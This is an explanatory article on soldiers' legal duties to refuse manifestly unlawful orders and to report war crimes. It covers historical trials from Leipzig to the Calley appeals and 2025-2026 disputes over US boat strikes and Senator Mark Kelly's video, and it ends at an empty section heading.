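# Military duties to report war crimes and refuse manifestly unlawful orders

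## What are soldiers required to do about a war crime?

Most armed forces require soldiers to refuse an order to commit a war crime if the order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary sense and understanding would recognise its illegality at once. Soldiers must also report any war crime they encounter to someone with the authority to act on it. The United States has published the most detailed rules on reporting. Paul Ney, then the Department of Defense's chief lawyer, wrote in *Reissuance and Implementation of DoD Directive 2311.01, DoD Law of War Program* (2020) that every member of the forces must comply with the law of war in good faith, refuse clearly illegal orders to violate it and report potential violations.

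### The law of war and war crimes

The law of war is the set of treaties and customs that limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Many lawyers call it international humanitarian law, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral organisation in Geneva that promotes it. Its central treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. All 196 states have ratified them, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, and customary rules bind every party to a conflict, including rebel groups. The law applies equally to both sides, so an army that started an illegal war and the army resisting it owe each other's prisoners the same treatment.

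Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may direct attacks at enemy fighters and military objects, but not at civilians or civilian objects such as homes and schools. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. When in doubt, soldiers must presume that a person is a civilian.

Under the rule of proportionality, soldiers may attack a lawful target, such as an ammunition store, even if they expect civilians nearby to die, unless the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A civilian death therefore does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law, which is one reason a witness may be unsure whether a crime occurred.

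Captives are entitled to humane treatment. An enemy who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. Lawyers call him *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". His captors may not kill, torture, threaten or humiliate him. They may hold him to keep him out of the war, but they may not punish a prisoner of war merely for having fought in it.

Some of these rules are harder for a soldier to apply than others. Anyone can see that an unarmed man sitting under guard is a prisoner, but judging whether a strike will cause excessive harm requires intelligence about the target and its value, and the person who carries it out seldom has all of it.

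A war crime is a serious violation of the law of war, and generally an intentional one. The ICRC's *Definition of War Crimes*, a chapter of its study of customary law, defines a violation as serious if it endangers protected people or property or breaches important values. The chapter cites the 1995 ruling in the case of Duško Tadić, in which the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reasoned that a soldier who takes a loaf of bread from a civilian in occupied territory violates the law of war, but not seriously. An act can be a war crime even if nobody dies, such as when soldiers fire at civilians but miss because the weapon malfunctions, or when they abuse a corpse.

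Whether an act is a war crime also depends on the offender's state of mind. International courts have held that war crimes must be committed wilfully, which covers recklessness as well as intention, though the exact standard varies from crime to crime. A disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who misjudges the likely harm may therefore break the rule of proportionality without committing a war crime. Deliberately killing a prisoner, by contrast, is a war crime in every kind of armed conflict.

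### Who does what in an army

In an army, orders pass down and reports pass up through a chain of command. In the US Army, a sergeant leads a squad of about nine soldiers and answers to a lieutenant, who leads a platoon of three or four squads. Above the lieutenant come a captain with a company of one or two hundred, a lieutenant colonel with a battalion, a colonel with a brigade and a major general with a division. From the captain upwards, these officers are commanders in the legal sense, which means they answer for what the unit does and can discipline its members. A commander therefore begins much of the work that a town divides between its mayor, police and prosecutor. Ney's overview gives examples of how commanders can keep a force within the law: training subordinates, issuing procedures, investigating allegations or passing them to investigators, and starting disciplinary action.

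Other officials work outside this chain of command. Judge advocates are military lawyers, some of whom advise commanders on the law while others prosecute or defend at trials. Ney tells service members with questions about the law of war to raise them through appropriate channels and, where appropriate, to consult the command's legal adviser. An inspector general takes complaints and investigates, so a soldier can complain without going through his own captain. Inspectors general are not fully independent, though, since the one in an Army division serves on the staff of the general who commands it.

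Army criminal investigators work for the Criminal Investigation Division, and Navy and Marine Corps investigators work for the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. They interview witnesses, collect physical evidence and give their findings to commanders and prosecutors.

A court-martial is a military criminal court. A military judge presides, and a panel of service members decides whether the accused is guilty, unless the accused chooses trial by the judge alone. The judge ordinarily also rules on whether a disputed order was lawful, according to the trial rules in *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook from The Orders Project, which connects service members who doubt their orders with experienced lawyers. Senior commanders traditionally decided which cases went to trial, but Congress gave that decision to specialist prosecutors for murder and certain other serious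 offences committed after late December 2023.

All of these people depend on someone reporting the crime to them. A killing in a remote compound may have no witnesses except the unit that carried it out and the victim's family, whom the army may never interview. Armed forces therefore require soldiers to report war crimes rather than leaving the decision to their conscience.

### Refusing and reporting

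In a hypothetical case, a patrol of eight soldiers captures a man at a farm. The man has given up his rifle when the sergeant in charge tells Private Hall to shoot him. Hall refuses. The sergeant then turns to Private Reed, who shoots the man. On the way back to base, the sergeant instructs everyone to say that the man reached for a weapon. Hall goes along with the story for the rest of his tour. Two days after the shooting, Reed tells the company commander, a captain, what happened.

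Hall did what the law required when he refused the order at the wall. The US Law of War Manual, which The Orders Project excerpts, gives almost this situation, the killing of defenceless people under a soldier's physical control, as an example of a clearly illegal order. But he has neglected his duty to report, and his silence helps the false account to stand.

Reed reported the killing but did not refuse the order. His report may bring the sergeant to trial and may earn Reed some leniency, but he is still guilty of the killing. He could try the superior orders defence, the claim that a soldier is not guilty because he was following an order. It would almost certainly fail, because any person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was illegal.

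Nobody ordered the five other soldiers on that patrol to shoot, so their clearest duty was to report. That duty is harder to apply to Reed, because his report would amount to a confession and American military law forbids compelling a suspect to incriminate himself. In practice, armies rely on reports from bystanders and soldiers like Hall.

A refusal concerns the soldier's own act, and the soldier must decide in seconds, without a lawyer and perhaps with an angry, armed superior nearby. Wrongly refusing and wrongly obeying are both dangerous. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code, a soldier who wilfully disobeys a lawful order from an officer or a sergeant commits an offence, while a soldier who carries out a plainly criminal order is liable for the crime.

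The duty to report covers violations by anyone. Ney notes that American commanders must report possible violations by enemy and allied forces as well as by their own. A soldier who witnesses a violation usually has time to think, compare memories with others and ask for advice before reporting it. The consequences also come slowly. The first conversation is followed by an inquiry, interviews and perhaps a criminal investigation and a trial, and the witness may spend many months of that time living and working beside the people he has accused.

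The two duties also require different levels of certainty. Ney's overview calls for soldiers to refuse *clearly illegal* orders but to report *potential* violations. Suppose an officer orders a gunner to fire on a house. The gunner suspects that a family is inside, but he cannot be sure, and the officer may have better information, so the gunner probably has no duty to refuse. If he later sees the bodies of children and no trace of an enemy, he has a potential violation to report, even though he still cannot tell whether anyone committed a crime. Those who receive the report are responsible for finding out.

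### From the Geneva Conventions to the individual soldier

The Geneva Conventions make states responsible for dealing with war crimes, and no article tells a private soldier to report one. Article 129 of the Third Convention, the *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, has a parallel in each of the other three Conventions. It requires a state that joins to pass criminal laws against "grave breaches", a list of the worst violations that includes wilful killing and torture. The state must search for people who have committed or ordered such breaches and bring them before its own courts, whatever their nationality, or hand them over to another state that has assembled a case. It must also take the measures necessary to suppress every other act contrary to the Convention. For these lesser violations, disciplinary penalties can be enough without a criminal trial, according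 to the ICRC's 2014 legal factsheet *Obligations in terms of penal repression*.

The rules on grave breaches apply only to wars between states. Many recent wars have been between governments and armed groups, as in Afghanistan for most of the two decades after 2001. In those wars, customary law requires states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces or on their territory and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects, according to the ICRC's *Penal Repression of Serious Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The factsheet also says that states must instruct their commanders to prevent and stop grave breaches and to act against subordinates who commit them, and that states must make these arrangements in peacetime.

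The closest treaty law comes to a duty to report war crimes is Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that 174 states have joined, though not the United States. It obliges states to require commanders to report breaches to the competent authorities, but does not extend this duty to ordinary soldiers.

Governments fill the gap through national law and military regulations, because a state cannot search for offenders it has not heard of. The US Department of Defense issued its first directive on the law of war in 1974. VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, describes it as an immediate reaction to the atrocities of American troops in Vietnam. The best known of these was the massacre at My Lai, where soldiers killed hundreds of villagers in March 1968. The current version dates from 2 July 2020, and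 the department still lists it among its directives in *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*. The directive binds American service members because it comes from their own government, so they have a duty to obey it as well as a moral reason to report.

Soldiers ordinarily report war crimes up the chain of command, which, Ney explains, allows commanders to carry out their responsibility to implement and enforce the law of war. This works if the commander wants to know about the crime, but the officer entitled to receive the report may have ordered, joined in or tolerated it, or may stand to be blamed for it. Even commanders who took no part can be criminally liable, under the doctrine of command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. That liability gives an honest captain a strong reason to act on Reed's account the same day, but it gives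 a captain who heard about an earlier killing and did nothing a reason to send Reed away. If the sergeant at the farm was acting on the captain's instructions, Reed has just given his evidence to the man it incriminates, who can now decide whether the investigators ever hear of it.

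## Which orders must a soldier refuse?

Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. They must also refuse orders to break the law of war that are less obviously illegal, if they know the orders are illegal. Courts worked out what counts as manifestly unlawful over about fifty years, nearly always in trials of men who had obeyed. They were deciding whether an order excused a crime already committed, which is a slightly different question from what a soldier should do when he hears the order.

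### The lifeboats of the *Llandovery Castle*

On 27 June 1918 a German submarine torpedoed the *Llandovery Castle*, a British hospital ship in Canadian service, off southern Ireland. The submarine's captain, Helmut Patzig, tried to hide the sinking by firing on the survivors, and everyone in two of the three lifeboats died. The Press Association's *War Criminals*, a cable report from early 1922, put the death toll at 234 of the 258 people on board.

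Patzig never stood trial, but in July 1921 Germany's Supreme Court in Leipzig tried two of his lieutenants, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, who argued that they had only followed his order. Under paragraph 47 of the German Military Penal Code, only the superior who gave a criminal order was ordinarily responsible for it, but a subordinate who knew that the order was criminal shared the guilt. The judges accepted that subordinates need not question their orders and may assume they are lawful. But they held that subordinates may not assume this when an order is "universally known to everybody" to be against the law, as *Law Reports Vol 11*, part of a post-war series on war crimes trials, translates the ruling. The judges expected such orders to be rare. Many rules of war were ambiguous, and officers often had to act on poor information, but everyone knew that a sailor may not kill defenceless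 people in a lifeboat.

The lieutenants also claimed that Patzig would have enforced the order at gunpoint. The judges did not believe this, because Patzig wanted to keep the sinking secret and could not have done so if his own officers had refused to help him. The court held that they should have refused, but it treated the unusual resolve this would have taken as a reason for a lighter sentence. Each man received four years for manslaughter, according to The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921). Former submarine officers helped both men escape within seven months, and neither finished his sentence. Dithmar's helpers bribed his warder, and he climbed the prison wall and jumped into a waiting car.

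German law made a subordinate's guilt depend on what he knew, and the Leipzig judges could infer that knowledge only because the crime was so obvious. A later defendant could therefore still claim that he personally had not known.

### Nuremberg

After the Second World War, the Allies denied the leaders of Nazi Germany the defence of superior orders. Under Article 8 of the charter of the International Military Tribunal, printed in *Nuremberg Charter excerpts*, an order from a government or a superior could not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could take it into account in sentencing. In its 1946 judgment, the tribunal said the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible". That test could excuse someone forced to obey at gunpoint, but it did not help Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, who had signed and passed on Hitler's criminal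 orders. The tribunal also refused to lighten his sentence.

American tribunals in Nuremberg then tried less senior defendants, including generals whose troops had shot thousands of hostages and other civilians in the Balkans. *The Hostages Trial* (United Nations War Crimes Commission, 1949) reports that the judges in the generals' case held that a subordinate lacks criminal intent if he did not know an order was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know. This standard is more lenient than the Nuremberg charter and closer to modern law. The judges conceded that an officer serving a dictator faces a terrible choice, but they thought subordinates had to be liable for obeying orders they knew or should have known were illegal, because otherwise enemy soldiers and civilians would have no protection against crimes ordered from above.

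Another of these tribunals tried commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS squads that shot Jews and other civilians behind the Eastern Front. Several argued that disobedience would have achieved nothing because a successor would have carried out the killings. The judges answered that no defendant could know what his successor would have done, and that in any event nobody would have died that day if he had refused. The passage is published as the Nuremberg Military Tribunal's *German Precedent on Superior Order Doctrine*. The judges relied on the Leipzig judgment to show that Germany's highest court had rejected the defence of superior orders a generation earlier.

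### Kafr Qasim

On 29 October 1956, the day Israel invaded Sinai, Israeli colonel Issachar Shadmi brought forward the curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border to five in the afternoon. Many villagers were still at work outside and had no way of hearing about the change. Major Shmuel Malinki, who commanded the border police battalion there, told his officers to shoot anyone found outdoors after five. When one of them asked about labourers on their way home, Malinki replied with an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on them". At Kafr Qasim the police stopped the returning villagers in groups and shot them, killing nearly fifty men, women and children. Most officers posted to neighbouring villages, who had heard the same briefing, let latecomers go home.

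In 1958 a military court convicted Malinki and seven others. Israeli law excused a soldier who obeyed an order unless the order was "manifestly unlawful". Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a warning flies over such an order like a black flag. Its illegality must be obvious and revolting to anyone who is not blind or corrupt. He excluded illegality that is half hidden or that only a lawyer could detect. An appeal court upheld his approach, and Israeli courts and soldiers still speak of the black flag.

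Under Halevy's test, Israeli law also requires a soldier to obey an order that is unlawful but not manifestly so, and protects him if he does. The convicted men had all left prison by 1960. Shadmi stood trial separately and paid a token fine.

### The Calley appeals

In March 1968, Second Lieutenant William Calley and men of his platoon shot villagers whom soldiers had rounded up at My Lai. A court-martial convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people. He testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered the men to kill everyone in the village, which Medina denied. The trial judge told the panel that such an order would have been illegal, but that if Calley had acted on it, they had to acquit him unless he knew it was illegal or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

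On appeal, Calley's lawyers objected to the word "ordinary" and wanted the panel to ask whether a person of "the commonest understanding" would have seen the illegality. Under that test, the Army could not punish a slow or poorly trained soldier for failing to think like an average one. In December 1973 the Court of Military Appeals, then the highest American military court, upheld the conviction by two votes to one. Judge Robert Quinn thought the choice of words made no difference in this case. He wrote that Calley had to know he could not kill infants and unarmed civilians who were unable to resist, whether he was the most ignorant man in the Army or the most intelligent.

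Chief Judge William Darden dissented. He thought it was unfair to expect a soldier under the stress of combat to make a refined legal judgment, and to treat him as a criminal if he guessed wrong, so he would have used the more forgiving standard. Neither judge defended what Calley had done. They disagreed about soldiers in less obvious cases, and Quinn's view prevailed. A civilian federal judge later threw out the conviction on other grounds, mainly the fairness of the trial, but a federal appeals court restored it in 1975. Calley spent about three years in custody, nearly all of it under house arrest.

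### The texts side by side

The Manual for Courts-Martial, the rules the president issues for American military trials, now includes the words "ordinary sense and understanding." The American provisions below are in The Orders Project's handbook. The last row comes from the 1998 Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined.

| Provision | Subject | Rule |
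|---|---|---|
| Article 90, Uniform Code of Military Justice | Disobeying a superior officer | A court-martial may punish wilful disobedience of a *lawful* command, by death in wartime and by up to five years' confinement otherwise |
| Article 92, Uniform Code | Disobeying regulations and other orders; neglect of duty | The order or regulation must again be lawful. A general order is unlawful if it is contrary to the Constitution, federal law or lawful superior orders, or if the issuer lacked authority |
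| Manual for Courts-Martial, on Article 90 | Presumption of lawfulness | A soldier may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and disobeys "at the subordinate's peril"; the inference does not cover a patently illegal order |
| Manual for Courts-Martial, Rule 916(d) | Superior orders defence | An order excuses the accused unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known |
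| Law of War Manual, section 18.3.2 | Duty to refuse | Soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, and orders they know to be illegal. The duty is limited where the subordinate is not competent to judge |
| Rome Statute, Article 33 | Superior orders defence | An order excuses the accused only if he had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful |

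A defendant in The Hague must meet all three conditions in Article 33, which classes every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. The defence is therefore available only for war crimes, and even then it will seldom succeed, because most of the war crimes the court tries are acts like murder and torture.

### May refuse, must refuse, punished for obeying

People who argue about unlawful orders often conflate three different claims. In November 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other members of Congress told American troops in a video that they *can* refuse illegal orders. Philip Lacovara, a former deputy solicitor general, defended the six in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Has It Wrong* (2025). He wrote that troops have both a right and an obligation to refuse an order they understand to be unlawful, then in the same argument turned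 to the rule that they have no excuse for obeying an obviously illegal one.

Kelly's claim is correct. Articles 90 and 92 make it an offence to disobey a lawful order, so a soldier who refuses an unlawful one commits no offence under them. This covers many orders unrelated to war crimes. For example, a private may refuse a captain's order to paint the captain's own house, because the order serves a personal end. But if the judge at his court-martial finds that the order was lawful, a soldier can generally expect to be convicted, however sincerely he thought it illegal. The Manual for Courts-Martial also rules out conscience, religion and personal philosophy as reasons to disobey an otherwise lawful order.

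The obligation to refuse is narrower, and the Law of War Manual confines it to orders that are clearly illegal or that the soldier knows to be illegal. He may presume that other orders are lawful and need not screen them for "questionable points of legality". Army doctrine is broader and less careful, because it says soldiers must disobey an unlawful *or immoral* order. A soldier who follows it and refuses an immoral but lawful order can be court-martialed.

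Maurer (2026), a retired Army judge advocate, points out in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that the Uniform Code imposes no criminally enforceable duty to disobey unlawful orders, and finds only a strong professional norm. If a soldier shoots a prisoner on command, prosecutors charge him with murder, and the order matters only if he raises it in his defence. A private who obeys an unlawful order to paint the captain's house commits no crime.

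A prosecutor might reply that Article 92 also punishes neglect of duty, and that a duty may come from a regulation, including the Department of Defense's requirement to refuse clearly illegal orders. The article's wording allows that theory, but Maurer evidently does not think it settled, because he asks Congress to write the duty to disobey into Article 92. Until Congress does, a soldier who obeys an order to shoot a prisoner and misses faces a charge of attempted murder, not of failing to refuse the order.

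### Four orders

**Shooting bound prisoners.** After a mass escape from the German prison camp Stalag Luft III in 1944, Hitler ordered the shooting of fifty recaptured Allied airmen. Some of the men who carried out the order argued before a British court, in language borrowed from the Leipzig case, that they had lacked positive knowledge of any illegality. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, answered that no one could rely on the order if he knew he was helping to kill recaptured prisoners who had done nothing but escape. *Law Reports Vol 11* notes that any other rule would have left Hitler as the only person punishable for fifty murders. A member of a firing squad could still have a defence if he honestly believed that a court had tried and condemned the prisoner, because he would have thought the execution lawful. The Stalag Luft III prisoners had received no trial, and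 the judge advocate thought the circumstances made this obvious to even the least intelligent person.

**Firing on shipwrecked survivors.** The Law of War Manual uses this as its example of a clearly illegal order, and Maurer has it in mind when he argues that nobody should have obeyed any order to kill the two men who survived the first American strike on an alleged drug boat in 2025. A British court in Hamburg applied the same rule in 1945 to the crew of the submarine U-852, who had machine-gunned survivors of the Greek steamer *Peleus*. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Peleus Trial* (1947) reports the case. The judge advocate accepted that no sailor can carry a library of international law with him, and said it might have been unfair to blame the subordinates if the question had needed careful legal study. But he said the illegality of this order was obvious to "the most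 rudimentary intelligence". The submarine's engineer, Hans Lenz, told his captain that he disagreed with the order and went below, but later came back up, took a machine gun from a sailor whom he considered unworthy of the task, and fired it himself. The court sentenced him to life imprisonment despite his earlier objection.

Suppose an officer orders a drone operator to strike a house where a bomb-maker is asleep, and the operator has just watched two children go in. Whether the strike is proportionate depends on how many bombs the man has made, whom he supplies and whether the force could catch him alone tomorrow. The order could therefore be lawful or criminal depending on facts that the officer may know and the operator may not, unlike an order to shoot a bound prisoner, which is always criminal. The operator should report the children and can ask whether a lawyer has reviewed the strike.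 If the officer repeats the order, the operator is entitled to presume that it is lawful and has no clear duty to refuse.

But if the operator learns from the officer that the bomb-maker left an hour ago, and that the officer still wants the house destroyed as a lesson to the neighbours, he must refuse, because he now knows that he is being told to kill civilians.

**Deployment to a war thought illegal.** An order to board an aircraft or drive a fuel truck does not tell a soldier to commit a war crime, even if she believes, perhaps correctly, that her government started the war illegally. In the Hostages case, the prosecution argued that Germany's invasions of Yugoslavia and Greece were criminal and that this made everything the occupiers did criminal too. The judges agreed that the invasions were criminal but rejected the conclusion, because the law of war binds both sides equally. International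 criminal law reserves the crime of aggression, meaning the launching of an illegal war, for people who control or direct a state's policy, which excludes a truck driver. American military courts have also declined to rule on whether a deployment is lawful, leaving that to the president and Congress. A deployed soldier keeps all her duties, and must refuse an order to shoot a prisoner as she would in any other war.

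### Is "manifestly" too narrow?

The doubtful strike shows a weakness in the manifest illegality rule that Mark Osiel, an American law professor, criticised in *Obeying Orders* (1999). On his account, an order is manifestly illegal when it would be criminal in any tactical situation, so a soldier can recognise it without using his own judgment. Its moral gravity, the irregular way it was given and the clarity of the rule it breaks all make its illegality obvious. Osiel thinks this test covers too few orders. Prosecutors tend to bring only cases of obvious atrocity, which leaves soldiers with almost no court decisions about harder ones. A soldier who has learned to look for a black flag of illegality may also stop looking once he fails to see one. Osiel would prefer a law that encourages soldiers to use their judgment and excuses only those whose mistake about an order's legality was reasonable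 in the circumstances.

One objection to requiring soldiers to refuse more orders is that it would weaken discipline. Armies need people to move at once, often into danger, on the word of someone who cannot stop to explain. If every doubt became a reason to refuse, a platoon under fire might start arguing. Darden objects that a broader duty would be unfair. A soldier has a few seconds and one view of the scene, while the court that judges him has months, the intelligence file and the names of the dead. He already risks prison if he wrongly refuses, and a broader duty would add the risk of prison for wrongly obeying in cases where even lawyers disagree.

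Both objections are strong against a general duty to refuse doubtful orders. They are weaker against Osiel's proposal, because a soldier who relies on better-informed superiors has usually made a reasonable mistake. The drone operator would still be excused. The proposal would remove the excuse for people in the middle, such as a guard whose sergeant tells him to keep a detainee standing and awake for three days because "legal has signed off on it". The guard might not see a black flag, but he has time, he can see the detainee, and he could ask to read the approval.

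Maurer would change the statute instead. He proposes a five-part definition of an unlawful order, a new offence of knowingly or recklessly giving one, and a requirement that leaders seek a judge advocate's advice when they are seriously unsure and have time. He would keep the presumption of lawfulness. His broad definition covers any order that is not clear, specific and narrowly drawn for a valid military purpose. Combined with his proposed duty to disobey such orders, it could expose a private to prosecution for carrying out a badly worded instruction. The offence of giving unlawful orders seems the better part of the plan, since it puts the risk on the person who had the staff, the lawyers and the time. Eugene Fidell, one of the handbook's editors, argued in 2020 that the law was probably already as clear as military operations allow.

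Little is known about how well soldiers would cope with a lower bar for refusing orders. Maurer cites a survey of more than 700 American paratroopers from the late 1970s, in which those most committed to the Army were the most likely to support obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, and to reject definitely illegal ones. These findings are about what soldiers said in clear cases, and Maurer knows of no study of how soldiers without legal training decide whether an unclear order is lawful. Based on his own service, he suspects that they consider the rank of the person giving the order, how much they trust that person, and how routine the task seems.

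## What happens to a soldier who refuses?

A soldier who refuses an order usually learns only months later whether he was legally entitled to refuse. Military law presumes that the order was lawful, so his commander can remove him from his post, reprimand him or charge him with disobedience the same day. If the case reaches a court-martial, the judge, not the panel, decides whether the order was lawful.

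The superior orders defence can excuse a soldier who obeys an unlawful order he believed was lawful. A soldier who refuses a lawful order he believed was unlawful generally has no equivalent defence, however reasonable his doubts were. When it is unclear whether an order is lawful, obeying is therefore safer for the soldier, whatever the consequences for the people the order affects.

In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia. A judge ruled that the order was lawful, and New left the Army with a bad-conduct discharge. In *Reforming Military Obedience*, the legal adviser Nohle cites New's failed appeals to show that American courts do not let soldiers use disobedience to contest an order's legality unless the order is clearly unlawful.

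### Ehren Watada

In June 2006, First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to board the aircraft taking his brigade from Fort Lewis, Washington, to Iraq. He objected to the war as a whole, having concluded that the invasion violated the Constitution and the United Nations Charter and that taking part would make him responsible for war crimes. He was not a pacifist, and he offered to serve in Afghanistan instead. The Army turned him down and charged him with missing his unit's movement and, for his public criticism of the war, with conduct unbecoming an officer. He faced up to four years in prison.

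In January 2007, after a pretrial hearing, the military judge ruled that the legality of the war was a political question the court could not decide, so Watada could not put his main argument to the panel. The trial opened in February. Watada had signed a document agreeing to certain facts, including that he had stayed behind. The judge thought this amounted to a confession, Watada insisted that it did not, and the judge declared a mistrial over the defence's objection. A federal judge then blocked the Army from retrying him on the main charges because the Constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offence. The government dropped its appeal in 2009, and the Army discharged Watada that autumn under "other than honorable" conditions.

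He avoided prison because of a procedural error, and no court considered whether he was right about the war. His case is little help in predicting how a soldier who refuses to shoot a prisoner would be treated, because a judge would have to rule on whether that order was lawful. It is more relevant to people who believe their orders are illegal because the whole operation is illegal.

### The boat strikes

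That problem arose again on 2 September 2025, when American forces destroyed a small boat in the Caribbean, killing eleven men whom officials described as drug traffickers from the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. More strikes followed in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Campbell (2026), in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*, reports that at least 68 strikes had killed 223 people by late September 2026.

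The Trump administration defends the strikes as acts of war. It maintains that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug-trafficking organisations that it has designated as terrorist groups. If so, members of those groups may be lawful targets, and American forces may attack them without first trying to arrest them.

Most critics reject the premise. In *Command and Consequence*, Russell argues that Congress has already specified what the government may do about drug smugglers at sea: board and seize the vessel, then arrest and try the crew. No statute allows the military to kill suspects as a punishment or a deterrent, and a president's order cannot supply that authority. Russell relies on *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which the Supreme Court held a Navy captain personally liable for seizing a ship, even though he was following instructions that went further than Congress's law.

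Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. According to Campbell, he found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were murders under international law and that the campaign could amount to crimes against humanity. He also rejected the claim that a terrorist designation alone entitles a state to use military force in self-defence. Saul's findings carry weight as an expert's legal assessment, but they do not bind an American court-martial. The article's headline calls the strikes war crimes, which is a different charge because a war crime requires an armed conflict, and the critics mainly argue that there is none.

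This dispute is hard to resolve for the people who carry out the strikes. One Air Force special operations veteran told Campbell that a door gunner may know only that the target is some kind of drug trafficker. Maurer thinks it may not be obvious to a service member without legal training that the campaign exceeds the president's powers or breaks federal murder law, even if it should be obvious to a military lawyer. On that view, a junior operator who fires has a defence, while one who refuses may face a judge who accepts the government's account of the conflict.

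The second missile fired on 2 September is a much easier case. Two men had survived the first and were clinging to the wreckage when the second killed them. CNN and The Washington Post reported in November that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone aboard, which Hegseth denied. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley, who directed the mission, had lawfully ordered the second strike to finish destroying the boat.

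That strike could have been illegal even in an armed conflict, because the law of war protects shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting. If there was no conflict, killing them was plainly murder. Legal analysts called the strike clearly unlawful, according to the description of *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders*, a podcast discussion among lawyers (Orpett, Rosenblatt and Vokey, 2025). The best defence would be that the missile was aimed at a wreck that still mattered militarily, and that the two deaths were incidental. That defence would need a convincing explanation of what threat the wrecked boat still posed.

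### The lawmakers' video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or intelligence services, released a video telling troops that they "can refuse illegal orders". President Trump called it "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!", and his press secretary later said he had not meant it literally. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from downgrading Sen. Mark Kelly's military rank, pay* reports that federal prosecutors tried to charge the six under a law against encouraging insubordination or disloyalty in the military. A grand jury declined to indict them in February 2026.

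The Pentagon could act directly only against Senator Mark Kelly, because he alone draws military retirement pay. Judge Richard Leon's opinion in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) describes what followed. Within a week of the video, the Department of Defense raised the possibility of recalling Kelly to active duty for a court-martial. On 5 January Hegseth formally censured him, accusing him of describing lawful operations as illegal and counselling troops to refuse related orders. Hegseth also began proceedings that could have cut Kelly's retired rank and pay, and warned of prosecution if Kelly continued.

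Kelly sued, and on 12 February Leon ordered the department to stop. The government had relied on cases that allow the military to restrict what serving members say. Leon wrote that no court had extended those cases to retired members, let alone to a senator whose duties include overseeing the military. Kelly's lawyers pointed out that he had only restated a settled rule of military law. Rizzo reports in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly* that they also cited Hegseth's own 2016 speech on the subject.

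The government appealed within two weeks. At the hearing on 7 May, the judges disagreed about whether Kelly had ever urged troops to disobey *lawful* orders. Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026) predicted a split decision. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that the panel leaned towards the senator but might rule without saying how much protection retired members' speech deserves. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

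Kelly's success so far does little for a serving soldier. Leon's ruling protects speech by a retired officer and doesn't change the military's power over active-duty speech. A sergeant who made the same video while serving would have a much weaker case, and one who refused an order on the video's advice would still have to persuade a court-martial judge that the order was illegal. Troops also saw how senior officials treated Kelly, a senator, after he recited the rule.

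### Objecting without refusing

Refusals inside a military unit may never become public, since a commander can quietly give the task to someone else. The most prominent known departure connected with the boat strikes is Admiral Alvin Holsey's. He led US Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Latin America and the Caribbean. Maurer writes that Holsey had expressed reservations about the strikes and chose to retire early, perhaps influenced by his legal advisers. The strikes continued after he left.

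Wes Bryant, a former Air Force strike controller who later led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, told Campbell that a planned strike can involve intelligence staff, controllers, commanders and lawyers, and that any of them can object. Objecting during planning carries less risk than refusing an order, because nobody has disobeyed yet, but it works only if others are willing to listen. In February 2025 Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, having described such officers as potential "roadblocks". Some service members looked for advice elsewhere, and lawyers working with The Orders Project reported more calls in late 2025.

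In spring 2026 the United States threatened to strike Iranian power plants, which started a debate about whether aircrews would have to refuse such orders. Power plants often supply armed forces as well as homes and hospitals, and American doctrine usually treats them as legitimate military targets. An attack on a particular plant must still satisfy the rule of proportionality. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for senior Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system, partly because of the expected harm to civilians.

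A pilot who receives the coordinates of a single power plant probably cannot tell whether destroying it is lawful. A planner whose target list covers a whole country's electricity supply knows far more and has time to ask questions. A leader's public threats could also change what the pilot knows. If an order's stated purpose is to make civilians suffer, the pilot can no longer assume that someone higher up has a military reason for it. But soldiers can only refuse orders, and the order that eventually follows a threat may have different targets and better stated reasons.

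### Three proposals for reform

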